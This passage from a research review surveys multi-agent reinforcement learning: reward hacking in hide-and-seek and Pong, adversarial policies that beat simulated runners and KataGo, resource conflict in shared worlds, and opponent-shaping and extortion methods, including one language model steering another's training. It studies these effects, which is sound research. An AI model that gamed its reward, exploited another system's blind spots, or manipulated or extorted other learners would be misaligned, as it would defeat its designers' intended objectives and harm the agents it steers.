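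In a variant of the game, seekers earned points by collecting 50 food pellets, and hiders lost whatever the seekers gained. During the preparation phase, which was meant to give the hiders time to get ready, two hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner, and the team then walled them in with long boxes. This strategy did not break the simulation's physics, but it surprised the researchers, who had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Trapping the seekers protected the food better than a fort would have.

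### Did the game teach general skills?

Agents can also learn to handle objects without an opponent if they earn a reward for novelty. For comparison, Baker and colleagues trained other agents with a curiosity reward of 0.1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent had already encountered a given situation. When only the boxes' positions defined a situation, the agent explored widely and moved the boxes often. When the definition also included the boxes' rotation and speed, or everything the agents could observe, they moved the boxes much less, because almost any small change counted as new. A more advanced curiosity method did only slightly better.

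With competition, the researchers did not have to decide in advance which changes were interesting. OpenAI also said the hide-and-seek agents' behaviour was easier for people to interpret, since the curiosity-trained agents seemed to move objects around aimlessly. Because that judgement came from watching the agents, the researchers devised five tests to measure what each type of training had taught. They trained the hide-and-seek agents further on each test and compared them with curiosity-trained agents and with agents that started from scratch.

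| Test | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| Count boxes that have moved out of sight | Slightly worse than curiosity-trained agents |
| Lock a box and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both other groups |
| Lock four boxes in an unknown order | Slightly better than both |
| Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as agents starting from scratch, but slower to reach it |

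The last result is the most informative, because these agents had built shelters in hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game to be easily reused. The two construction tests support this, since agents from the first stage, before they had used any tools, did about as well as agents from later stages. Memory did improve with training. On the test of returning to the start, agents from the sixth stage scored 20% higher than agents from the first.

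Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, raised the same issue with Quanta Magazine. He asked whether such work aims to adapt agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to produce agents that can solve unfamiliar problems on the spot. The test results fit the first description better.

### Wrestling with a bonus that fades

Hide-and-seek could rely on a simple reward because even clumsy agents sometimes lose sight of each other. A simulated humanoid that moves at random falls over, so it almost never wins a fight by chance and has nothing to learn from. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) dealt with this in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* by adding a shaping reward and then removing it.

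They built four contests for two agents: a race to opposite goals, a runner against a blocker, a penalty shoot-out, and sumo wrestling. In sumo, an agent wins by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of the ring. The winner receives +1,000 and the loser −1,000, and in a draw both receive −1,000. The total reward at step t was

rₜ = αₜsₜ + (1 − αₜ)R

where sₜ is the shaping reward and R is the result of the contest, which counts only at the final step. The weight αₜ fell steadily to zero during roughly the first 10–15% of training. From then on, only the result mattered.

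A humanoid wrestler's shaping reward gave it 5 points for each timestep it spent upright and subtracted 5 for each timestep it did not. It also subtracted the wrestler's distance from the centre of the ring and small penalties for effort and impact. To test the effect of fading out the shaping reward, Bansal and colleagues trained other agents that kept the full shaping reward throughout. The wrestlers learned to stand up and move to the centre of the ring, but little else. In the shoot-out, the goalkeeper learned to stand but not to defend, and the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. Agents whose shaping reward had faded clearly beat them in both games.

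A rough calculation shows why a permanent bonus discourages fighting. Suppose a bout lasts at most 500 steps and the only shaping reward is 5 points for each step spent standing. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.995, a wrestler that stands still until time runs out collects about 920 points in bonuses and loses about 80 for the draw, for a total of 840. If it attacks and wins at step 100, its total is 1,000. If it attacks and loses at step 100, its total is about −210. Attacking is worthwhile only if it succeeds at least 87% of the time. Once the bonus is gone, a draw is worth about −80, a win at step 100 about 610 and a loss about −610, so a 43% chance of success is enough.

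Unlike potential-based shaping, a fading bonus changes which policies are best, but only until the bonus ends. Early experience can still affect what agents settle on later. *CompetEvo* (2024), which used a similar race to opposite goals, began training with rewards for basic movement. Without those rewards, a spider-like agent could learn to jump over its opponent and avoid contact. This was a good way to win the race, but the researchers considered it undesirable because they wanted a physical confrontation.

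Bansal and colleagues also included some of their own preferences in the reward for winning. They gave a goalkeeper that stopped a shot 500 extra points if it had touched the ball and another 500 if it was still standing, because these bonuses made its play look more realistic.

The choice of training opponents also affected the results. When agents trained only against the latest version of their opponent, one often pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. The researchers therefore drew opponents at random from earlier in training. They compared four ways of choosing opponents by having the trained wrestlers fight one another. Humanoids that had faced only the latest version won 25% of their bouts, while those that had faced versions from the more recent half of training won 63%. For four-legged wrestlers, drawing from the whole of training worked best, winning 50% of bouts compared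 with 34% for training against only the latest version.

Some of what the wrestlers learned was useful outside their matches. A humanoid wrestler exposed to simulated wind stayed up for an average of 372 steps at the weakest force tested, compared with 179 for an agent trained alone to walk. At the strongest force, the wrestler lasted 123 steps and the walker 95. The wrestler had not encountered wind in training, but it had learned to keep its balance while an opponent pushed it.

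### Football with self-adjusting bonuses

In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) used match results, rather than a designer's judgement, to determine when to fade out a bonus. They trained 32 agents to play two-a-side football in MuJoCo, drawing four at random for each match, so every agent played with and against many others. The players had round bodies with two short arms and could pass through one another, which made fouls impossible. A match ended with the first goal or after 45 seconds.

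Each agent's reward was a weighted sum of a reward for scoring, a penalty for conceding, a bonus for moving towards the ball, and a bonus when the ball moved towards the opponents' goal. The bonuses helped agents early in training, but an agent whose reward gave too much weight to moving towards the ball would just chase it.

Within matches, each agent learned to maximise its own weighted reward. Between matches, a second process compared the agents' results. If an agent's expected win rate against another fell below 47%, it could copy that agent's network and reward weights, with small random changes to the reward weights. An agent that collected many bonuses but lost its matches would therefore tend to be replaced, along with its reward weights. The same process also adjusted the separate discount factor for each part of the reward.

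The weight on the reward for moving towards the ball fell quickly, and that reward's discount factor shifted towards immediate gains. The agents gave increasing weight to goals further in the future. The penalty for conceding a goal shrank almost to nothing at first, then grew again near the end of training, when the agents had learned to attack and began to defend.

The agents' play changed along with the weights. At first both teammates rushed at the ball and crowded around it. Later they spread out, and passes of more than 10 metres became as common as interceptions over that distance, although no part of the reward was for passing. In one test, the researchers gave a player the ball, put two opponents in front of it and placed a teammate to one side. They ran 100 attempts with the teammate on the left and 100 with the teammate on the right. An early version of the agent completed 0 and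 31 passes respectively, and a version with 16 times as much training completed 76 and 56.

This method guards against bonus farming only to the extent that match results measure good football, and those results depend on the opponents. The researchers selected three strong teams, A, B and C, from earlier training runs. A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Yet a standard rating system put B well ahead of A and predicted that B would win 62% of their matches. Selecting teams by their results can therefore favour those that exploit the weaknesses of common opponents.

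### Winning by falling over

Training against past opponents and large populations should make agents harder to exploit, because they have to cope with many styles of play. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested how well this worked for agents released by Bansal and colleagues. The researchers froze one of these agents, the victim, and trained a new agent, the adversary, to beat it. Because the victim was fixed, the adversary faced an ordinary single-agent problem. It could play the victim any number of times but could not inspect the victim's network. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of what the victims had received.

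In the runner-and-blocker game, a normal blocker stopped the runner 47% of the time. An adversarial blocker stopped the runner 86% of the time without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner lost its balance and fell too, even though its path to the finish line was open.

The researchers suspected that the sight of the adversary's body was confusing the runner. To check, they made a masked version of the runner that always received the same typical starting position for its opponent, whatever the opponent was actually doing. The table gives the share of games each runner lost:

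| | Against a normal blocker | Against the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Runner that sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Masked runner | 78% | 1% |

As expected, masking made the runner do worse against a normal blocker, but the masked runner almost always beat the adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning by affecting what the runner observed, not by getting in its way. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time, so strange behavior alone did not explain the effect. The adversary had found particular positions that made the runner's network respond badly.

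The attack's success varied by game and by victim. In humanoid sumo, falling over loses the match, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell while trying to tackle it in 88% of bouts, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of bouts, less than normal opponents did. It also did poorly in sumo between four-legged agents. Gleave and colleagues think this is because a four-legged victim observes only 15 numbers describing its opponent's joints, compared with 24 for a humanoid, so the adversary has fewer ways to mislead it.

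Further training against the adversary reduced its success rate to around 10%, but the runner forgot how to play normal opponents. Training against both adversarial and normal opponents mostly solved that problem, although the normal blocker still won nine percentage points more often than before. The researchers then trained new adversaries against the improved runners. These won at least as often as the original had, but they did it by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. The extra training had made the runner harder to confuse, so its opponents had to make physical contact to win.

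### The same weakness in Go

The simulated athletes were not especially skilled, so poor training might have caused their weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tried the same approach on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and it plays far better than any human when it searches enough positions. Wang and colleagues could run its network on any position but could not see its weights.

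The first adversary trained against KataGo exploited the way a Go game ends, which is when both players pass. The adversary scattered a few stones in areas that KataGo controlled. KataGo, playing without search, passed as if those areas were already its own, and the adversary then passed too. Under the computer rules that KataGo used, the leftover stones prevented those areas from counting, so KataGo lost. This worked in 99.9% of games, although training the adversary took only 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. After KataGo was given a rule against passing too early, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

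Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the corrected program. The adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo usually rated its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, a search that can take over an hour each time.

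Human amateurs could beat this adversary at Go, but one of the researchers, an expert player, learned its attack from game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would normally make a human professional almost certain to beat any opponent.

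KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The improved program beat the original adversary in nearly every game. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the improved program when it searched 4,096 positions per move, using a slight variation of the same attack.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three broader defences. They first attacked newer versions of KataGo that had trained on many more ring positions. An adversary beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary exploited a different weakness in the December 2023 version by inducing it to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo then needed to capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions made that move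 illegal. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but worked less well against deeper search.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo reliably beat the earlier attackers, but a newly trained attacker, using less than 5% as much computing power as the defended program, beat it in 81% of games at 512 positions per move. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, and that program also lost to ring attacks.

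These defences had some effect. The nine rounds of training, for example, made KataGo harder to exploit when it searched deeply. But most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring, a shape that people can easily learn to handle. Since changing the network did not remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. A program that always faces an opponent with the same blind spots may never meet the positions that would expose them.

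### When winning is the intended objective

Most of these agents earned their reward by winning, as the designers had asked, so whether they hacked it depends, as with Cicero, on what else the designers wanted. The wrestlers that stood still clearly did hack their reward, because their bonus led them away from winning. A surfing seeker, however, does find the hiders, and violates only an unstated expectation that the physics be realistic.

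Small changes to the scoring rules can also affect whether an agent learns an exploit. In Bansal and colleagues' version of the runner-and-blocker game, a blocker that stopped the runner earned 1,000 points if it was still standing at the end and nothing if it was not. Gleave and colleagues counted any failure by the runner as a win for the blocker. Their adversary never stood up, so it would have earned nothing for its victories under the original reward. The runner would still have had the same weakness, but training on that reward would have given a blocker little incentive to find it.

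A designer can stop agents from exploiting a flaw in the simulated physics by fixing it. Correcting an opponent's behaviour was less reliable, because adversaries repeatedly found new ways to beat the improved versions of the runner and KataGo. An exploit that works against one opponent may also fail against another, as happened with the masked runner and the amateur Go players.

The experiments with frozen victims show that an agent can learn to exploit an opponent that is not learning. They do not show how much the continuing arms race contributed to the exploits in hide-and-seek. The order of the stages suggests that it mattered, because surfing had little value until the hiders had locked the ramps away. A direct test would be to freeze the hiders at that stage and see whether the seekers still learned to surf.

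Contests also can't show how agents with separate rewards may all end up worse off when they draw on the same resources. In a hide-and-seek game between equal teams, one side gains exactly what the other loses, so no strategy can leave all the agents worse off.

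## Shared worlds with separate rewards: scarcity, retaliation and influence over other learners

Games with mixed rewards fall between pure contests and pure teamwork, because the agents' interests only partly clash. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) moved the video game Pong from one extreme to the other by changing a single number. In Pong, two players each slide a paddle up and down to knock a ball past the other. Each agent used Q-learning, with a neural network estimating the value of each action from the screen image.

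An agent always lost 1 point for missing the ball. The researchers varied the reward for scoring from +1, the normal rule, down to −1. At +1, one agent's gain is the other's loss. At −1, both agents lose a point whenever either of them misses, so both do best by keeping the ball in play. The table shows how pairs trained with some of these rewards played:

| Reward for scoring | Hits per point | Frames before the next serve |
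|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 114 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 410 | 592 |
| −1 | 655 | 393 |

As the reward changed in even steps, the average rally length fell slightly, recovered, and then jumped when the reward went from −0.5 to −0.75. Rally lengths varied widely at the last two settings, because in some rallies the agents kept the ball going almost indefinitely. Both moved to the top edge of the screen and hit the ball straight back and forth. A small share of each agent's moves were random, and at the edge a random move could push the paddle in only one direction.

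The serving times show a mild case of reward hacking. The agent that had just scored was supposed to put the ball back in play. When scoring earned zero or negative reward, agents stopped choosing to serve, and play resumed only when a random move launched the ball, after roughly 400 frames. Tampuu and colleagues wanted the cooperative agents to keep the ball in play for as long as possible, but their formula gave the same reward whether the ball was in play or waiting to be served.

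Evenly matched agents should not have served at any scoring reward below 1. At 0.5, for example, each would lose 0.25 points per rally on average. They may have served anyway because Q-learning tends to overestimate future rewards. In the fully competitive game, where two equal players should expect about 0, both networks predicted about 0.5 in most situations.

### Scarcity and aggression

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is a single move. Agents that share a fishery or a road cooperate, or fail to, through long series of moves that they must first learn to carry out. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, extended the idea of a social dilemma to such cases. Let R be an agent's reward when both cooperate, P its reward when both defect, S its reward for cooperating with a defector, and T its reward for defecting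 against a cooperator. The game is a social dilemma if

R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S

and at least one of two temptations exists: greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The prisoner's dilemma has both.

To apply this test to a Markov game, the researchers trained many agents and sorted their policies by some measure of behaviour, such as how often the agents attacked. They then paired the peaceful and aggressive policies in every combination and used the average total rewards as R, P, S and T. If the four numbers pass the test, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

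In their first game, Gathering, two agents collect apples on a small grid for 1 point each. A collected apple grows back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and an agent that takes two hits disappears from the game for a set time. Firing earns no reward, so an agent benefits from it only by having the apples to itself while the other is gone.

After 40 million steps of training, agents fired most often when apples grew back slowly or when hits removed the victim for longer. Longer removals made attacks more common because they gave the attacker more time alone with the apples. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, agents gained nothing by removing each other and did not learn to attack. Most settings that qualified as social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples,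 whereas a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one had none.

In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a certain distance earns a reward, which is larger if both are there. Raising the bonus for a joint capture or increasing the reward distance made joint captures more common. The wolves learned to cooperate either by meeting first and then hunting together, or by having one wolf find the prey and wait for its partner.

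Leibo and colleagues also compared agents with smaller and larger neural networks. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack, probably because they help most with the harder skill in each game. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while almost ignoring the other agent, but it must track a moving rival to hit it. In Wolfpack, hunting together requires tracking the other agent, while hunting alone is simpler. Both games can produce the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so an analysis of payoffs alone would not have predicted that larger networks would have opposite effects on cooperation.

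The attacks in Gathering are not clearly reward hacking, because the researchers were modelling how conflict arises and had no intended objective that the agents could fail to meet. A designer who wanted the pair to gather as many apples as possible would consider the attacks a failure, since two aggressive agents earned less than two peaceful ones in every setting that was a social dilemma.

### Overharvesting and territory

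Apples in Gathering always grow back. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied a game in which agents can destroy the supply. An apple's chance of growing back at each step depends on how many other apples remain within two squares. The chance is 10% with five or more, 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none. A patch stripped of all its apples stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. As in Gathering, agents can fire a beam, which here removes any agent it hits for 25 steps.

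A single agent's reward reveals little about how such a group is doing, so the researchers tracked four measures. Efficiency is the total reward per step. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards, so it is low if they strip the map early. Peace is the average number of agents in play, not removed by a beam. Equality is

E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

where Rᵢ is agent i's total reward and N is the number of agents. It equals 1 when all agents collect the same amount, and 1/12 when one agent out of twelve collects everything.

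Training went through three phases. In the first, which lasted about 900 episodes, the agents were clumsy, apples stayed plentiful, and efficiency was near its peak. The agents found no benefit in firing and largely stopped. They also got better at finding dense patches, and in the second phase they harvested so quickly that the apples could not recover. At the worst point, the map was bare halfway through each episode, and agents collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

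The harvest recovered from about episode 1,500 because the agents had begun attacking one another. When few apples remained, removing a rival left more for the attacker, and over time agents attacked even when apples were more plentiful. Each hit took an agent out of play for 25 steps, so fewer agents harvested at once and the apples had time to grow back. Efficiency and sustainability rose slightly above their original levels, while peace declined. In a version without the attack beam, agents harvested much less sustainably.

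Perolat and colleagues also trained an agent alone, on a small map where an agent moving at random sometimes took every apple. The trained agent learned to harvest almost as well as possible without exhausting the supply. Unlike the fishing crews in the earlier example, a lone agent suffers all the later losses from its own overharvesting, so ordinary learning corrects the mistake. The comparison is good evidence that the collapse came from the agents' interaction, although the two maps differed in size.

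In another experiment, only one of twelve agents could fire. It kept the others out of part of the map, harvested there sustainably and collected more apples than they did. The other eleven exhausted the rest of the map. When all twelve could fire, the layout of the map determined whether territories formed. On maps divided into walled regions, each with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard a region collected far more than the others. Where one region was also more fertile, the other agents never caught up. With extra entrances or no walls, the first agent to learn had no such advantage.

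The attacks eased one dilemma but created another. Late in training, an agent that fired earned more than one that did not, however many others fired, so the only equilibrium was for all of them to fire. But the group collected the most when seven agents did not fire.

### Rewards that include other agents' outcomes

If agents overharvest because their rewards leave out the harm to others, a designer can add a term for it. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed one from behavioural economics, where it describes people who dislike unequal outcomes. Each agent i in a group of N received

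uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N−1) Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the ordinary reward and eᵢ is a running total of agent i's recent rewards in which older ones count for less. The running total is necessary because agents eat apples at different times, so comparing rewards at any one step would give mostly noise. The α term penalises an agent for having less than others, and the β term penalises it for having more, which the researchers loosely call envy and guilt.

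The values that worked best were α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose one agent in a group of five has a running total of 10 and the other four have 6. If the leader has the guilt term, it loses 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 per step. If one of the others has the envy term, it loses 5/4 × 4 = 5 per step.

Hughes and colleagues tested both terms in two games with five agents. Harvest resembles Perolat and colleagues' game, except that the beam takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the sender. In the other game, Cleanup, apples grow only if agents leave the orchard to clear waste from a river. Cleaning earns no reward, so each agent does best if another agent cleans.

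The guilt term worked well in Cleanup. When all five agents had it, two settled into cleaning large amounts of waste and the group collected many apples. An agent could reduce its penalty most quickly by cleaning, which gave the others more to eat. The envy term did not help. In Harvest, the guilt term brought only a small improvement, but a single agent with the envy term was enough to produce a sustainable harvest, because it fined the agents that took too much.

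Both terms worked partly by giving agents immediate feedback about distant consequences. Overharvesting reduces an agent's own reward only much later, which makes the connection hard to learn, while an inequality penalty arrives immediately. When the researchers delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared.

Each fine in Harvest destroyed as much reward as 51 apples provide, and Hughes and colleagues describe the resulting cooperation as "grossly inefficient". The envy term can also reward pure destruction. In a smaller game, two agents sat in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent had a button that removed its neighbour's remaining apples but gave the poorer agent nothing. Agents with the envy term pressed it. The researchers saw this as matching how some people behave in experiments, but it lowered the group's total reward, which a designer might have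 added the term to raise.

A different weakness of the guilt term is that it restrains only the agents that have it. A purely selfish agent in Cleanup can stay in the orchard and eat apples that others' cleaning makes possible. It gets no penalty for earning more than the others, and the guilt term gives an agent that cleans while earning less than everyone else no incentive to stop or retaliate. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable", because guilt produced cooperation only when a large share of the group had it. They inferred this from the group results and did not measure how much a selfish member gained. The weakness may not matter to a designer who controls every agent, but it would in an environment that other people's agents can enter.

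### Steering another agent's learning

All these agents treated the others as part of the environment. An agent can instead choose actions for their effect on what the others will learn, which researchers call opponent shaping. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced an algorithm for this, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ the agents' expected total rewards. A naive learner, like the gradient learners in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, changes its policy by

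Δθ₁ = δ ∂V₁/∂θ₁

where δ is the size of its learning step. It follows the slope of its own reward as if the other agent's policy were fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise the reward it will get after the other agent's next learning step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). It assumes that the other agent is a naive learner with step size η, so that

Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂

For a small step, the reward that agent 1 wants to raise is approximately

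V₁ + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂

Agent 1 then needs the slope of this expression with respect to its own policy. The first part gives the naive gradient. The second part is a product, so its slope has two terms. Foerster and colleagues kept the one in which agent 1's policy alters agent 2's learning step, and dropped the other. The result is

Δθ₁ = δ [∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η (∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)]

The factor ∂V₁/∂θ₂ is how much agent 1 gains from a change in agent 2's policy. The factor ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ is how much agent 1's policy changes the direction in which agent 2 learns. Their product is agent 1's gain from steering agent 2.

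In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma this extra term is zero. Agent 2 gains 1 point by defecting whatever agent 1 does, so agent 1 has no way to change what it learns. Repetition makes steering possible. Suppose agent 2 cooperates in a fraction q of rounds. Agent 1 cooperates with probability x if agent 2 cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise defects. Over a long game agent 1 cooperates in a fraction xq of rounds. With the same rewards as before, the averages per round are

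V₁ = 1 − xq + 3q

V₂ = 1 − q + 3xq

Suppose x and q are both 0.5. The naive slope for agent 1 is −q, or −0.5, because agent 1 loses a point when it returns a favour. A naive agent 1 therefore lowers x. Once x falls below 1/3, agent 2's slope, 3x − 1, turns negative and agent 2 learns to defect. For a LOLA agent with η = 0.1, the extra term is 0.1 × (3 − x) × 3 = 0.75. The total slope is then +0.25, so agent 1 raises x and agent 2 learns to cooperate.

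Foerster and colleagues tested the algorithm with rewards of −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and 0 and −3 when only one agent defects. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The average rewards per round were:

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
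| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat (cooperating first, then copying the other agent's last move) with a probability of 81%, compared with 20.8% for pairs of naive learners. Nobody had programmed tit-for-tat into the agents or rewarded them for fairness. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent earned more, but the naive learner also earned more than the −1.99 it would have earned with another naive learner.

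LOLA also worked when agents had to estimate the slopes from samples of play, though less reliably. In the Coin Game, each of two agents earns 1 point for any coin it picks up, but the other agent loses 2 points if the coin is its colour. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. This share fell to about 60% when they had to infer the other agent's policy from its behaviour instead of reading it directly.

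### When both agents try to steer

A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is naive, which is false whenever the opponent is also a LOLA agent. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes LOLA's failures to the same expectation, and its more stable algorithm restores a term that LOLA dropped.

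Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, showed how much reward agents can lose through the mistake in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves wins 1 point from the other, but if both go straight, they each lose 100. Against a naive learner, a LOLA agent scored 0.94, close to the maximum, by going straight until the other learned to swerve. Two LOLA agents used the same tactic on each other and averaged −85.96.

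LOLA also looks only one learning step ahead and requires a model of how its opponent learns. Lu and colleagues proposed an alternative, M-FOS, which treats the opponent's entire learning process as a larger game in which each step is a whole episode of the ordinary game. At each step, M-FOS chooses a policy for the episode and collects the reward, and then the opponent updates its own policy. M-FOS learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over 100 such steps, so it can accept a low reward in one episode if the opponent's resulting policy leads to higher rewards later. It doesn't need a formula for the opponent's learning, although in these simple games it had access to the opponent's current policy.

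In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same rewards as in Foerster and colleagues' tests, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. The learner could have averaged at least −2 by defecting in every round. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner became cooperative, then alternated between defecting and a policy that gave the learner some reason to cooperate. The learner changed its policy gradually, so it was always responding to what M-FOS had just stopped doing.

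The method also worked in the Coin Game, where M-FOS saw only the effects of its opponent's past actions. It scored 44.26 against an ordinary learner, which scored −24.62. Two M-FOS agents trained together avoided heavy losses. Each scored 20.56 in the Coin Game, and in the prisoner's dilemma they largely settled on tit-for-tat, averaging −1.01. Lu and colleagues encouraged this by training each agent mostly against naive learners at first, then gradually replacing those with other M-FOS agents.

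### Extortion

Lu and colleagues also built an opponent that did not lag behind, because it could see M-FOS's next policy and calculate the best response before playing. M-FOS found a different strategy against this opponent and still averaged −0.71, more than either agent would get from mutual cooperation. Its policy was close to extortion, a type of strategy that Press and Dyson (2012) had discovered mathematically and named in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*.

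An extortion strategy forces the two players' scores to stay in a fixed relation that favours the extortioner. Press and Dyson's example uses rewards of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects. The extortioner remembers only the previous round and cooperates with these probabilities:

| Previous round | Probability that the extortioner cooperates |
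|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Over a long game, whatever the opponent does, these probabilities guarantee that

extortioner's score − 1 = 3 × (opponent's score − 1)

The extortioner therefore gains three times as much as the opponent above the 1 point that mutual defection pays. The results for three simple opponents are:

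| Opponent | Extortioner's score | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |

In the last row, the opponent always cooperates, and the extortioner ends up cooperating in 7 rounds out of every 11. The extortioner earns (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 3.73 per round, and the opponent earns (7 × 3)/11 = 1.91. The opponent would get 3 if both always cooperated, but it cannot reach that by changing only its own policy. Its reward rises as it cooperates more, so a learner that follows its own reward ends up raising the extortioner's reward too. In Press and Dyson's simulations with an extortion factor of 5 instead of 3, every learner they tried eventually gave the extortioner its maximum score.

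The learner in this exchange is optimising its reward correctly, but it treats the extortioner's policy as fixed, which may be a mistake. Press and Dyson point out that an opponent who believed the extortioner might relent could hold out for a fairer split by refusing to cooperate, though this would reduce both players' rewards. Refusing would not help against an extortioner that never changes its strategy.

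People sometimes give in to extortion as well. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, human subjects played against computer programs. When the game was long enough and the subjects knew they were facing a computer, extortion earned more than a generous strategy, and over half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation.

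Extortion is less successful when extortioners often meet each other. Two players using the strategy above will eventually both defect in the same round, and neither cooperates again after that. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) showed that in large evolving populations, generous strategies that forgive defection replace extortionate ones. A tactic that exploits one learner effectively may therefore not spread through a population of learners.

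### Shaping a language model

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested whether one language model can steer the training of another. Two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, played repeated games by producing one token per move, such as C or D. One copy was a naive learner that updated after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes, so its total reward reflected how the learner had changed in the meantime. Both prompts described the rules and the previous round, and the shaper's also included a running count of past outcomes.

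Two naive copies converged on mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, as simpler agents do. A shaper steered its opponent towards outcomes it could exploit in the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and matching pennies. In two games designed to favour cooperation, shaping improved the pair's combined results. The shaper influenced its opponent only through its own moves and never saw the opponent's parameters.

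The language models wrote no reasoning and chose between only two actions, so the experiment mainly shows that opponent shaping works with this type of network and training. The learner also updated its parameters between episodes, and the shaper could influence those updates. A deployed model with fixed parameters could be steered only through what it reads during a task, which the experiment did not test.

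### How far the results depend on the learner and the settings

Small worlds are useful because researchers can change one incentive and keep everything else the same. If agents start attacking each other when the only change is that apples regrow more slowly, scarcity is the cause. Such experiments can show that an incentive is enough to produce a behaviour that agents were never told to adopt. They are much weaker evidence of how common the behaviour will be elsewhere, because the results also depend on design choices that have little to do with incentives.

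One such choice is how much an agent values the future. Leibo and colleagues found that more patient agents defected more in both Gathering and Wolfpack, whereas patience made cooperation possible in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Gathering, this is probably because attacking a rival takes time now and brings extra apples later, so only a patient agent finds it worthwhile. Agents that trained on a larger store of past experience defected less in both games. In Gathering, the extra experience helped agents dodge the beam more than it helped them aim it, and in Wolfpack it gave them more chances to learn to hunt together.

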